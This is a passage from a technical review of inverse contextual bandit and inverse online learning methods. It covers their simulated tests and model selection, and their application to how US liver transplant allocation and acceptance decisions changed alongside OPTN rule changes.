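T-REX had errors of 1.43 to 1.48, about three times as large as the error from assuming equal weights. It treated later choices as more rewarding than earlier ones, which can be wrong because the cases differ. Suppose a doctor picks the worse drug for a fairly healthy patient in spring, with a reward of 0.3, and the better drug for a very sick patient in winter, with a reward of −0.2. T-REX would rank the winter choice higher and could conclude that severe illness adds to the reward. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar explanation, that patients who arrive later may be sicker and do worse however much the allocation policy has improved. We can infer little from this failure about how T-REX performs with a proper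 ranking.

### A rule introduced and withdrawn

Hüyük and colleagues ran a separate test of abrupt changes with 2,500 organ arrivals and four features: waiting time, creatinine, bilirubin and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots). For the first third of the record, the simulated clinicians chose by waiting time alone. They then followed a rule based on MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a severity score computed from blood tests, which ranked patients by

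9.57 × log(creatinine) + 11.2 × log(INR) + 3.78 × log(bilirubin)

For the last third they went back to waiting time.

NB-ICB had an average belief error of 0.308 (standard error 0.024). The change-point method with five parts had an error of 0.310 (standard error 0.032), so the test doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. With ten parts, the change-point method had an error of 0.369. The static method had an error of 1.158, because one set of weights can't describe both waiting time and MELD.

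Dividing the record into parts worked much better here than in the main test. Even a division into ten equal parts gave an error of 0.422, about a third of the static method's. Each part contained 250 choices for estimating four weights, compared with 50 choices for eight weights in the main test. For a long record with a few abrupt changes, a simpler method that looks for change points may therefore do as well as NB-ICB. NB-ICB's advantage is that the observer doesn't have to decide how many parts to use.

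### When the observer's settings are wrong

B-ICB ran with α at 20 and σ at 0.10, the values that the simulation used for the sampling learner. An observer of real doctors doesn't know these values. Because α sets the unit of reward, an observer who assumed an α of 10 for the stationary decision-maker would infer weights twice as large as the true ones, though their relative importance would still be right. The absolute values of the true weights add up to at least 1 − 0.477 = 0.523, so the error would be at least 0.523, worse than assuming equal weights. The reported errors therefore show how accurate B-ICB is when the observer already has the correct units.

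NB-ICB's settings for how quickly beliefs change are also chosen by hand, but an observer could estimate them. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning* applies a similar random walk to 94,871 choices by animals in a listening task. It estimates a separate step size for each weight by choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If the estimated step size for a weight were close to zero, the observer would have evidence that the weight hadn't changed.

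Hüyük and colleagues tested the methods under a wrong assumption about the form of the rewards. They replaced age, INR and weight difference with their squares in the simulated decision-makers' reward, but kept the original features in every method's reward model. Either B-ICB or NB-ICB, their two algorithms, still had the lowest belief error for six of the seven decision-makers. For the sampling learner, the errors were 0.164 for B-ICB, 0.213 for the static method and 0.233 for NB-ICB. For the stepping learner, they were 0.140 for NB-ICB and 0.189 for B-ICB.

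The static method did best for the stationary decision-maker, with an error of 0.125 and a standard error of only 0.01. This supports the suspicion that its poor average in the main test came from a few bad runs. For the linear learner, B-ICB's error of 0.378 was higher than the 0.332 from assuming equal weights. A feature that matters only in combination with another, such as a donor's age when the recipient is older, would be a harder test than squares.

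### Better beliefs without better predictions

Hüyük and colleagues also tested how well each method reproduced choices. They measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the estimated and true probabilities of each choice, which is 0 when the two are identical. For the sampling learner, the divergence was 0.025 with the static method, 0.024 with B-ICB and 0.036 with NB-ICB. NB-ICB therefore predicted this learner's choices less well than the static method, even though the beliefs it inferred were closer to the truth on average.

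These differences are too small to detect in a record of ordinary length. Over 500 new choices, an advantage of 0.001 per choice would typically make the record only about e^0.5, or 1.6, times as probable under B-ICB as under the static method. For the stepping learner, the static method's divergence was 0.064 and NB-ICB's was 0.029, which by the same calculation would make the record about 40 million times as probable under NB-ICB. Predictions can therefore reveal a large change of practice but may not distinguish a gradual learner from someone who knew the payoffs all along. Petriconi and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that large and small payoff gaps produce nearly the same behaviour once a learner's choices concentrate on one option.

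Hüyük and colleagues could calculate these divergences only because they knew the true probabilities. With real data, researchers usually fit a model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest. Hüyük and colleagues call this "impossible" for a decision-maker who changes over time, because their algorithms infer beliefs from the whole record and would infer the wrong trajectory if some choices were missing.

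### Holding back the end of the record

An observer can avoid that problem by holding back the end of the record instead of choices from the middle. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* (Aubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure for people who learn during an experiment. The observer fits each candidate model to the first part of the record. For each remaining choice, in order, the observer then records the probability each model assigned to the choice actually made, based on everything that happened before it. The observer selects the model with the highest sum of log-probabilities.

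Suppose the doctor gave the new drug to three of her first five patients and then to each of the next three. A static model fitted to the first five choices predicts the new drug 60% of the time, so it gives the three later choices a joint probability of 0.6³, or 22%. Suppose also that the observer knows the average of her results stayed at 0.5. The learning model then gives the later choices probabilities of 77%, 81% and 85%, for a joint probability of 53%. The learning model predicts the held-back choices better, and it can update on each one after predicting it.

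James, Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues (2023), in *Strategy inference during learning via cognitive activity-based credit assignment models*, had already used a hold-out procedure for learning data, despite an earlier review that advised against it when observations depend on each other. In their simulations it identified the right kind of model more than 67% of the time. Aubert and colleagues add a general guarantee. If the observer holds back h choices and compares M models, then on average

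H² of the chosen model ≤ λ × (lowest KL divergence of any candidate) + c × (log h + log M) / h

H² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and ranges from 0 to 1. λ can be any number above 1, and c depends on λ. When h is large, the chosen model is therefore nearly as good as the best candidate, though the best candidate may be poor. The constant c in the proof is above 200, so with six models and 250 held-back choices the last term is greater than 1, and the bound holds whichever model is chosen. For records of that length, an observer has to rely on simulations to judge how well the procedure works.

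Their other method uses the whole record for fitting and charges each model for its complexity, like the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For n choices and a model with D separately learned parts, it minimises

−(log-likelihood) / n + c × (log n)² × D / n

Here c is a different constant, which the observer has to tune. The error bound again shrinks roughly as 1 over the number of choices, but it applies only while the learner still has a reasonable chance of picking every option. For the bandit algorithms the researchers analyse, the theory guarantees only that this period lasts about √n choices, or 22 out of 500. In practice they used all 500, which improved the estimates.

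Aubert and colleagues tried both methods on a task in which people sort nine objects into two categories and learn after each choice whether they were right. Each of six models divides the objects into groups and runs a simple bandit learner for each group. One model treats all nine objects alike, others group them by shape or pattern, and the most complex learns every object separately, which corresponds to memorising the answers. The researchers simulated 100 learners from each model. For five of the six models, both methods picked the wrong model less than 35% of the time. For memorisers, only the AIC-type method was right more than 60% of the time.

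In data from 176 real participants, the AIC-type method classified about 70% as memorisers, but that figure depends on c. With the chosen value of c and 500 choices, an extra group has to raise the log-likelihood by only about 0.46, compared with 1 under ordinary AIC, and in simulation the method sometimes wrongly picked the memorising model. With a larger c, the method had a lower average error in simulation but almost never identified memorisers.

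Estimated beliefs and a choice rule together give a probability for every choice, and Hüyük and colleagues used such probabilities to compute their divergences. Inverse contextual bandits could therefore be compared with the methods of Aubert and colleagues, who say they can't make the comparison because their methods produce a policy and inverse contextual bandits produce a reward function. An observer could estimate B-ICB's ρ_env and first belief from the early part of a record, then predict each later choice from the contexts and choices before it, averaging over the unseen rewards. The hold-out guarantee would cover these predictions, since it requires only that they use no later information. Researchers working on inverse online learning have scored predictions of clinicians' choices on real organ offers.

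The experiments on sorting objects are easier in one respect, because the experimenter sets the rewards and knows what each participant saw. Aubert and colleagues also warn that holding back the end of a record for testing doesn't suit people who change how they learn partway through, since the observer would fit the old strategy and test it on the new one. The researchers also can't average over many different splits, as ordinary cross-validation does, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

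## Learning the updating rule from outcomes: inverse online learning

B-ICB has to infer what results a doctor saw, and it assumes that she learned from them by Bayes' rule. Many hospital records contain results, such as whether the patient recovered or died, as well as choices. An observer who has the results can estimate the updating rule instead of assuming one. Alex Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) developed a method for this in *Inverse Online Learning* and applied it to offers of donor livers. (This is not the Chan who worked on the assistive bandit.) Online learning means learning from cases one at a time as they arrive, and the inverse problem is to work out how somebody did so.

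### Perceived and true effects

In each case, the decision-maker either acts or doesn't, for instance by accepting a liver for a patient or turning it down. Each option has a potential outcome, and she sees only the outcome of the option she chose. The true treatment effect for a case with features x is the expected outcome with treatment minus the expected outcome without it. The perceived treatment effect is the same difference as the decision-maker estimates it at time t:

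τ̃(x; t) = μ̃₁(x; t) − μ̃₀(x; t)

Chan and colleagues use records of outcomes to infer what experience the decision-maker had when she made her next choice, whereas medical statisticians usually use them to estimate the true effect of a treatment. They don't assume that the effect she perceives approaches the true one, even over a very long record, because she may learn badly.

### From memory to choice

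The model works through every case in the same order:

1. A neural network takes the decision-maker's previous memory and the features, choice and outcome of the last case. It returns a normal distribution, and the model draws her new memory from it. The memory is a list of numbers that summarises her experience so far.
2. Another network converts the memory into a set of weights, ω_t, with one weight per feature.
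3. The perceived treatment effect is the weighted sum of the new case's features, τ̃_t = ω_t · x_t.
4. She treats the patient with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ̃_t − β))). Here β is the perceived effect at which she is equally likely to treat or not, and α sets how sharply her choices change around that point.

The memory network is the updating rule. It doesn't receive the new case's features, so the memory has to represent a general opinion about treatment, not just a prediction for the next patient.

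A learned rule can capture reactions that depart from Bayes' rule, as the example of the doctor with two features shows. After her first patient, her weights were (0.3, 0.3), which made the new drug worth 0.6 for a patient over 70. If α is 2 and β is 0, she would prescribe it to such a patient 77% of the time. A younger patient then had a result of −0.6. If she follows Bayes' rule, the drug's perceived value for older patients falls to 0.42 and her chance of prescribing it falls to 70%. A more easily alarmed doctor might lower the value to −0.2 and prescribe the drug only 40% of the time. B-ICB could explain that doctor's behaviour only by inferring something else incorrectly, such as the result she saw. The memory network can learn the stronger reaction if it appears often enough in the records, and it can likewise learn that a doctor gives extra weight to recent or very bad results.

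The perceived effect is linear in the features at any one time, though the weights can change after every case. Chan and colleagues argue that doctors are unlikely to think in higher-order terms, and point out that clinical guidelines often use linear cut-offs. Linearity also makes the weights easy to interpret. A single network that combined memory and features could fit more complicated opinions, but the observer couldn't easily tell what those opinions were.

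In principle the decision-maker has separate weights for the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it, but her choices depend only on the difference. If a patient's expected outcome is 0.5 with treatment and 0.2 without, the decision-maker behaves exactly as she would if the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. Chan and colleagues therefore fix the weights for the untreated option at zero, so the remaining weights describe the difference. The observer can't tell from them whether a transplant centre has come to think better of transplants or worse of waiting. As in B-ICB, the choices also don't determine the unit of reward, so the observer can interpret only the relative sizes of the weights.

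### Training with hidden memories

The observer never sees the decision-maker's memories. To calculate the probability of a record, he would have to average over every sequence of memories the decision-maker might have had, which is too hard to do exactly. Chan and colleagues instead train an extra network, called the inference network, to generate plausible memories. For each case, its inputs are the previous memory and a summary of the record from that case to the end.

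In each round of training, the program draws a sequence of memories from the inference network and adjusts all the networks to increase

(log-probability of the recorded choices given the memories) − (divergence of the proposed memories from what the updating rule predicts)

The first term favours memories that explain the choices. The second is a penalty, needed because the inference network has access to the choice it is meant to explain. Without the penalty, the network could store each choice in the memory just before that choice, leaving the updating rule untrained. With it, the best memories explain the choices and are ones the updating rule could have predicted from earlier cases. On average, the expression can't exceed the log-probability of the recorded choices, so increasing it is a workable substitute for maximising that probability directly. This approach is called variational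 inference.

The updating rule can also fit changes that have nothing to do with outcomes. The memory changes after every case, so it can count cases, and the model could represent a new guideline as a change that occurs after a certain number of them. A change in the inferred weights therefore doesn't show that the decision-maker learned from her patients.

### What the assumptions exclude

Chan and colleagues state three assumptions and acknowledge that nobody can usually verify two of them, shared information and choosing what seems best.

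Shared information means the record contains everything the decision-maker knew when she chose, and nothing else. This condition fails if a surgeon turns down a liver for reasons missing from the record, such as how it looked or a phone call with the donor's hospital. It also fails if the record includes information from after the decision. The available features in the liver data include the time from the organ's recovery to its transplantation, which a clinician considering an offer can't yet know exactly.

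The method assumes that decision-makers choose what seems best, so they are more likely to treat a patient when the perceived effect is larger. This rules out deliberate exploration, such as giving a patient a drug that seems slightly worse to learn about it. Chan and colleagues think this is acceptable in medicine and suggest that later work could add the value of information to the outcome. Strictly speaking, the assumption also rules out posterior sampling, in which choices depend on uncertainty as well as on the expected effect. With a constant α, a doctor's growing certainty would wrongly appear in the model as a better opinion of the drug, as it does in NB-ICB.

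They also argue that a clinician who violated this assumption would have to be acting maliciously. That claim is too strong, because the outcome in the liver data is survival time, and a clinician may reasonably turn down an organ because the patient doesn't want the operation or another patient needs it more.

The remaining assumption, continual adaptation, is that the decision-maker may change her strategy after any case. It excludes very little, since a decision-maker who never changes also satisfies it. The model's timing is more restrictive, because the updating rule uses each outcome at the next case, while a patient's survival time may not be known for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision. Even so, a busy centre may have to answer many more offers before that death occurs.

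### Tests on simulated learners and real offers

For the simulated test, Chan and colleagues created a learner who sees five features per case and starts with random weights. After each outcome, she changes the weights for the option she chose by

−λ × (expected outcome − actual outcome) × features

where λ is a fixed learning rate. This rule differs from the Bayesian one because experience never makes her less responsive. With a single feature equal to 1 and a λ of 0.1, a result from 20 cases ago counts only 12% as much as the latest one, whereas B-ICB's rule would count them equally.

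In 10,000 runs of 50 cases, the method correctly identified which option the learner thought better 99% of the time, compared with 52% for an estimate of the true treatment effect. Chan and colleagues describe the example as extreme and designed to make existing approaches fail. The true effect is a weak baseline because it isn't an estimate of the learner's opinion, and a comparison with B-ICB would have been more informative. The 99% figure also measures only how often the method identified the option she preferred, not how accurately it recovered her updating rule.

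Chan and colleagues took the liver data from the US transplant registry and had about 500,000 records from 31 centres after removing incomplete ones. They trained the model on 114,314 records from one centre, chose its settings on 21,067 from another and tested it on 14,295 from a third. The model therefore describes a centre's policy rather than any one doctor's opinions.

They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Average precision measures how concentrated the accepted offers are at the top of the ranking.

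| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 ± 0.006 | 0.677 ± 0.011 |
| Deep imitation network | 0.803 ± 0.002 | 0.655 ± 0.001 |
| Linear imitation | 0.798 ± 0.002 | 0.647 ± 0.001 |
| Imitation with a penalty on implied rewards | 0.797 ± 0.008 | 0.662 ± 0.003 |
| Best choice under estimated true effects | 0.553 ± 0.008 | 0.510 ± 0.002 |

Inverse online learning had the highest AUC, but it ranked only about two more pairs in a hundred correctly than the deep imitation network did. Its average precision was 0.015 higher than that of the next best method, a lead only slightly larger than the two margins of error combined. The deep network did hardly better than the linear one, which suggests that using linear weights reduces performance little here.

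Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to letting the policy change over time. Another possible reason is that their model uses earlier cases, while the imitation methods use only the features of the current one. If a centre tends to accept offers in runs, for example because it has surgeons free that week, earlier choices would help predict the next one even if nobody was learning. A fairer test would give the imitation network the same history.

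The method in the last row, which assumes that clinicians know the true effects and choose accordingly, did little better than guessing. Either the clinicians perceived the effects differently, or the estimates of the true effects were poor, or the clinicians were considering more than survival. The test can't separate these explanations.

Chan and colleagues also tried their method on three datasets without recorded outcomes, using the patient's next state instead. The AUC was 0.686 ± 0.092 for antibiotics in an Amsterdam intensive care unit, 0.942 ± 0.031 for corticosteroids in the UK's cystic fibrosis registry and 0.965 ± 0.031 for oxygen therapy on general wards in California. These results are weak evidence about learning because the same patients appear repeatedly over hours or years. The cases therefore aren't independent, and a patient who was on oxygen four hours ago is probably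 still on it.

### When a rejected offer ends badly

The decoded weights show how a centre's priorities change over the years, including how much the MELD score matters. The updating rule also shows how a single outcome changes the next decision. Chan and colleagues measured how far the decision boundary, which separates offers the model predicts a centre will accept from those it predicts the centre will reject, moved after a rejected offer. A bad outcome moved the boundary further towards acceptance than a good outcome did, so the centre became less likely to reject the next offer.

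A Bayesian learner would react in the same direction, because a death after a rejection is evidence that waiting is dangerous, and could react much more strongly to a death than to a survival. Suppose a centre expects 10% of patients to die soon after it rejects an offer for them. Under Bayes' rule, the expected change in its opinion is zero, so a death has to change its opinion nine times as much as a survival does in the other direction. To show that a centre overreacts, an observer would have to compare the size of the shift with what Bayes' rule predicts, and Chan and colleagues don't make that comparison. They also warn that their method gives only one plausible explanation of behaviour and can't establish what anybody was thinking.

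### How doctors react to bad outcomes

Researchers have also studied such reactions directly, by comparing a doctor's decisions before and after a bad outcome. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, 2006) studied 530 Ontario doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while on warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. It compared how each doctor treated other patients in the 90 days before and after the bleed, adjusting for those patients' risks of stroke and bleeding. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21% lower afterwards (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). For a doctor who had been prescribing it to half of these patients, that would mean a fall to about 44%. Prescriptions of ACE inhibitors, an unrelated type of drug, didn't change significantly, so a general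 change in the doctors' prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

Whether this is an overreaction depends on how much the doctors already knew. Suppose a doctor's opinion of warfarin is as firm as if she had seen 1,000 patients, 30 of whom bled. One more bleed raises her estimate of the risk from 3.0% to 3.1%, which should hardly affect her prescribing. If her opinion is only as firm as if she had seen 30 patients and one bleed, the estimate rises from 3.3% to 6.5%. B-ICB could fit a strong reaction by inferring that she began with a weakly held opinion, but it would then predict that her reactions would shrink as she treated more patients.

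Choudhry also found no significant change in a doctor's prescribing after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. This is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian would learn from the harm done by withholding a drug as well as from the harm done by giving it. The liver model suggests that transplant centres do react to harm after inaction, since they became readier to accept offers after rejecting one that ended badly. Staff at a centre may feel more responsible for a death after turning down a particular organ than a doctor does for a stroke in a patient she never put on warfarin. B-ICB cannot represent this difference, but a learned rule can, because its inputs include both the choice and the outcome.

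Obstetricians seem to react to their most recent case. The economist Manasvini Singh studied health records of 86,000 deliveries. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, she found that after complications in one mode of delivery, doctors were more likely to use the other for their next patient, whether or not that patient's condition called for it. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh describes a doctor who becomes more likely to perform a caesarean because her last patient haemorrhaged during a vaginal delivery. Patient Safety Solutions reports Singh's view that a win-stay-lose-shift rule loosely predicts this behaviour. For a doctor who has delivered hundreds of babies both ways, one more complication is very little evidence about which is safer. An observer who assumed Bayesian updating would have to treat the switch as a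 slip or as a sign that the doctor had been very uncertain.

Some reactions also fade. In *Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly analysed 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at 104 US veterans' hospitals. After a doctor diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, her rate of testing for the condition rose by 15% for ten days, but was no higher than before over the next 50 days. Under B-ICB's rule, the case would keep its full weight, and her opinion would return to its old level only as contrary evidence accumulated. The drop in warfarin prescribing, by contrast, was greater among patients treated later after the bleed. A rule that simply gives recent cases more weight would therefore not describe both groups of doctors.

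The closest parallel in transplantation is *Recency Bias in Organ Transplantation*, a conference abstract on kidneys. It reports recency bias in centres' use of organs after accounting for donor quality, differences between centres, trends over time and each centre's standing with regulators. Giving recent results extra weight can be rational. If a centre's surgeons or patients are changing, old results are a worse guide to the next transplant, and a Bayesian who knew this would discount them. B-ICB has no such discount because it treats the true reward parameter as fixed. Kidney transplant surgeons interviewed for *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons* were wary of overcorrecting after isolated incidents, though some had changed their practice, especially how they explained risks to patients.

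These studies are good reasons not to take Bayes' rule as a literal description of how doctors learn. B-ICB may still approximate their average opinion over many cases, but it is much less trustworthy on how they responded to a particular result. When outcomes are available and the record is long, estimating the updating rule is the better choice. With only a few hundred cases, a neural network is likely to overfit, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

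Even a learned rule can misrepresent a doctor's reaction that isn't a change of belief. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, found that doctors in China shifted briefly to defensive medicine after malpractice lawsuits. The doctors reacted similarly whether the hospital won or lost, and far more strongly to a nonfatal assault on a colleague, so Fang and colleagues attribute the response mainly to psychological costs. Doctors' reactions to a patient's death also depended on how recently there had been a lawsuit. Clinical records alone would show similar deaths followed by different changes in treatment, and inverse online learning would have to represent the difference as a change in the perceived effect of treatment.

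Bad outcomes can also change which patients a doctor sees. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, clinicians reported becoming more risk-averse after a patient's death and avoiding high-risk cases. Their later cases would then depend on earlier outcomes, but inverse online learning and inverse contextual bandits both assume that cases arrive independently.

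## What the methods found in liver transplantation

Both groups of researchers applied their methods to liver transplants in the United States. Hüyük and colleagues studied which waiting patient received each donor liver, and Chan and colleagues studied whether a transplant centre accepted the livers offered to its patients. In the first study, two of the blood tests used to calculate the MELD score gained importance after the score came into use in 2002. In the second, the score itself lost importance. Much of what happens to a donor liver is set by written rules, so interpreting either result requires knowing those rules.

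### How the rules changed

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for US transplant hospitals. According to OPTN's *Liver Timeline*, its first liver policy, in 1987, gave patients points for medical urgency, waiting time and blood group, among other things. In 2002 MELD became the measure of urgency. Under the original formula, doubling INR adds 7.8 points to a patient's score, doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling bilirubin adds 2.6.

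The score understates how urgently some patients need a transplant. Someone with a small liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests and still need a transplant before the cancer spreads. According to OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, a transplant programme can request an exception score if it thinks a patient's score doesn't reflect their urgency, and a review board approves or denies the request. Patients with liver cancer have been able to get exception points since 2002. In 2015 OPTN made them wait six months for the points and capped their scores at 34.

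OPTN also changed how far a liver can travel. From 2005, patients anywhere in the donor's region with a score of 15 or more came ahead of less urgent patients nearby, and in 2013 OPTN widened sharing for patients with scores of 35 or more. In 2016 it added blood sodium to the score. In December 2018 its board voted to replace the old local areas and regions with circles drawn around the donor hospital (OPTN, 2020). A federal court order restored the old boundaries in May 2019, according to Transplant Living, and the circles took lasting effect in 2020.

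Liver allocation rules have changed since the period that Hüyük and colleagues studied. In July 2023, a new formula for scoring medical urgency added albumin (a blood protein), an adjustment for women and new coefficients (OPTN, *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*). In 2026, a liver generally still goes first to the most urgent patients listed within a certain distance of the donor hospital (OPTN, *Current policy & guidance*). Many exception scores now depend on the median score at transplant around that hospital. A patient given three points less than the median, for example, can have different scores for different livers (OPTN, *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*).

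OPTN had planned to replace this system with one that ranks patients by points, without fixed boundaries. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* lists urgency, biology, access and efficiency as the factors that would earn points. In July 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network told it to pause the work, though OPTN (2025) stressed that this was not a cancellation.

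### Which patient received each liver

Hüyük and colleagues started with the records of 308,912 patients who had waited for a liver or received one between 1995 and December 2020. They removed patients who never had a transplant, who were under 18 or had a donor under 18, or who had missing values in the main features. That left 31,059 patients, each matched with a different donor. They drew 2,500 of these donor livers at random and, for each, added two other patients who were on the waiting list when the liver arrived. The decision-maker in their model therefore chose among three patients, using the same eight features as in the main simulations.

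The study did not use patients' survival as the reward, because real allocation scores depend on what doctors know at the time of the decision. Using survival would also have required assuming how strongly each death or recovery changes the decision-maker's beliefs.

The analysis used NB-ICB, which lets beliefs drift without modelling why. B-ICB would have been a poor fit because it infers a learner's certainty from the cases in the record, and this record is a sample of only 8% of the eligible cases.

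A feature's relative importance is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight weights. In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important features. Both gained importance over the 2000s, lost some towards the end of the decade and gained again from 2015. Bilirubin, the other blood test in the original MELD formula, did not start gaining importance until 2008.

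Hüyük and colleagues attribute the first rise to MELD, the fall to growing use of exception points and the second rise to the 2015 cap. The link to MELD is the most convincing. INR and creatinine have the largest coefficients in the MELD formula, and their raw weights also became more positive over time, as they should if sicker patients were getting priority.

Exception points could produce the fall even if blood tests count for exactly as much as before among patients without exceptions. Suppose one patient has liver cancer, a MELD score of 12 from blood tests, and an exception score of 28. Another has no cancer and a MELD score of 24. The liver goes to the first patient. Cancer isn't among the eight features, so the observer sees the patient with the healthier blood tests get the liver and lowers the weights of INR and creatinine. As more patients get exceptions, the weights fall.

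The dates of the changes are less certain than their directions. If the sampled livers were spread evenly over the 25 years, each year would provide about 100 choices from which to estimate eight weights. For six of the seven decision-makers in the simulations, fitting eight weights separately to every 50 choices was less accurate than assuming equal weights. NB-ICB does better by linking neighbouring cases, but a rise that seems to start in 2015 could plausibly have started a year earlier or later. Repeating the analysis on other samples from the 28,559 unused livers would show how much the trends depend on which livers were sampled.

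### Shares that have to add up to one

Relative importance doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of reward, but when one feature's share rises, the shares of the others must fall. Suppose INR and creatinine each have a weight of 3 and the other six features each have a weight of 1, for a total of 12. INR's share is 25%. If bilirubin's weight then triples to 3, the total becomes 14 and INR's share falls to 21%, although its weight hasn't changed.

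Something like this may have happened around 2008, when bilirubin gained importance shortly before or while INR and creatinine lost it, so exception points are only one possible reason for the fall. A plot of the raw weights would help to separate the two explanations, because a rise in bilirubin's weight alone would leave the raw weights of INR and creatinine unchanged.

The late rise in bilirubin's weight is hard to explain, since bilirubin entered the ranking in 2002 along with the other two tests. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller role in the formula may have become apparent only later, when patients were generally much sicker. But MELD uses the logarithm of bilirubin, whereas their model is linear in bilirubin itself. A rise from 2 to 4 milligrams per decilitre adds 2.6 points to the MELD score, or 1.3 per milligram, while a rise from 10 to 12 adds only 0.7, or about 0.35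 per milligram. Other things being equal, bilirubin's weight in their model should therefore have fallen when patients were sicker.

### Whether to accept an offer

Chan and colleagues examined the weights in their model of acceptance decisions at two-year intervals. MELD was the main consideration when it was introduced, but it then became less important and the centre's policy stabilised.

They suggest that clinicians grew reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some turned down livers even for patients with high scores in the hope of a better match. They cite a 2012 study by Lai, Feng and Roberts, which they say found that 84% of patients who died while waiting had a MELD score of at least 15 and had already declined at least one offer. That figure shows that centres often declined livers for seriously ill patients, but not that they did so more often as the years went by, which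 is what a falling weight implies.

The two studies can both be right because they concern different decisions. By the time a centre gets an offer, the allocation rule has used MELD to decide which patient is next. The centre then judges whether the liver suits that patient, and can consider the state of the organ and whether other centres have turned it down. Most of its offers are also likely to be for patients with fairly high MELD scores, which leaves little variation from which to estimate the score's effect on acceptance.

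Giving sicker patients priority can make a centre more selective about the livers it accepts for them. Suppose a very ill patient has a 5% risk of dying in any week without a transplant. The liver on offer would give her a 70% chance of long-term survival, and a better one would give her 80%. If low priority means waiting four weeks for the better liver, she has an 81% chance of surviving the wait, and her overall chance is 81% of 80%, or 65%, so the centre should accept the first liver. If high priority brings the better liver within a week, her overall chance is 95% of 80%, or 76%, so the centre should decline the first. OPTN reports that the 2013 change shortened waits for patients with scores of 35 or more. A high score could therefore have become a weaker reason to accept a liver even if no centre changed its beliefs about what the score means.

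### The rule as the decision-maker

When a liver becomes available, a published rule ranks the waiting patients, so most of what Hüyük and colleagues describe as changing beliefs could be changes in the rule. Their own simulation shows that the method can do little to distinguish the two. The simulated clinicians complied with an allocation rule that was introduced and then withdrawn. They learned nothing, yet NB-ICB correctly found large changes in their weights.

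Changes in geographic rules would also affect the weights. Before 2005, a local patient with a score of 12 could receive a liver ahead of a patient elsewhere in the region with a score of 25. From 2005, the patient with the higher score came first. Hüyük and colleagues describe drawing the two comparison patients from those on the waiting list at the time, and distance from the donor isn't one of their features. An observer who compared these two patients would therefore conclude that blood tests had become more important, when OPTN had only changed the area within which the tests counted.

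For each rule change, the table compares the reported trend in the importance of INR and creatinine with the effect the change should have had if nobody's judgement had changed.

| Change | Expected effect on INR and creatinine | Trend in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MELD introduced, 2002 | Up | Up during the 2000s |
| Wider sharing for scores of 15 or more, 2005 | Up | Up during the 2000s |
| More patients with exception points | Down | Down towards 2010 |
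| Wider sharing for scores of 35 or more, 2013 | Up | No rise reported until 2015 |
| Exception points delayed and capped, 2015 | Up | Up from 2015 |
| Sodium added to the score, 2016 | Slightly down, because sodium isn't among the features | Still up |

The rules alone would explain most of the pattern. They would not explain the lack of a rise in 2013, the continued rise after 2016 or the delay in bilirubin, but these are all small enough to be due to chance, smoothing or the use of shares. The study therefore provides little evidence that doctors learned anything about which patients benefit from a transplant.

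It may still be useful for checking whether a policy changed practice, which is one of the main uses that Hüyük and colleagues propose. Practice doesn't always follow the published ranking, since some livers go to patients out of sequence, contrary to OPTN policy. ConsultantLive reports on research presented in 2025 that found this favoured a small group of centres. To study judgement rather than compliance, an observer could add each patient's place in the official ranking as a feature. Any weight that INR or creatinine still had would then reflect choices that the ranking didn't determine.

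A new rule can also result from learning by the people who write the rules. OPTN updated the coefficients in 2023 because it knew more about how to predict deaths, but it also adjusted the score for women to make access fairer, which is at least partly a matter of values.

Centres have more freedom in acceptance decisions, so the study by Chan and colleagues is better evidence about judgement. It is also narrower, because they trained their model on offers to a single centre. Even at that centre, the allocation rules determined which patients got offers and how soon another liver would come.

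### Patients missing from the record

Hüyük and colleagues kept only patients who eventually had a transplant, which may also have affected the weights. If the comparison patients came from this group, as their description implies, the comparison excludes anyone who died waiting after a liver went to somebody else.

Comparing recipients with the patients who survived the wait makes illness look more important than it was. Suppose half the patients on a waiting list are very ill, the other half are moderately ill, and a lottery decides who gets each liver. Half of the recipients will be very ill. Among those who miss out, suppose 50% of the very ill and 10% of the moderately ill die before another liver comes. Only 36% of the survivors will be very ill, so an observer who compared the two groups would conclude that the lottery favoured very ill patients.

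This bias probably doesn't explain the rise after 2002. According to OPTN, fewer patients died on the waiting list after MELD was introduced, so the bias should have shrunk, which would have lowered the weights. But it could have made the weights too high throughout, and any later change in deaths on the list would look like a change in priorities.

The effect of dropping patients with missing values is harder to assess. If centres recorded INR less consistently before it became part of the score, the 1990s patients who remained in the data may have been unusual. Comparing the proportion of records removed in each year would show whether this was a problem.

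### One decision-maker, many people

A belief trajectory describes one learner who remembers earlier cases. Chan and colleagues treat a whole transplant centre as that learner. The decision-maker in the other study is a larger group that includes the people who wrote the rules, the organisations that offered the livers and every centre that turned a liver down before another accepted it.

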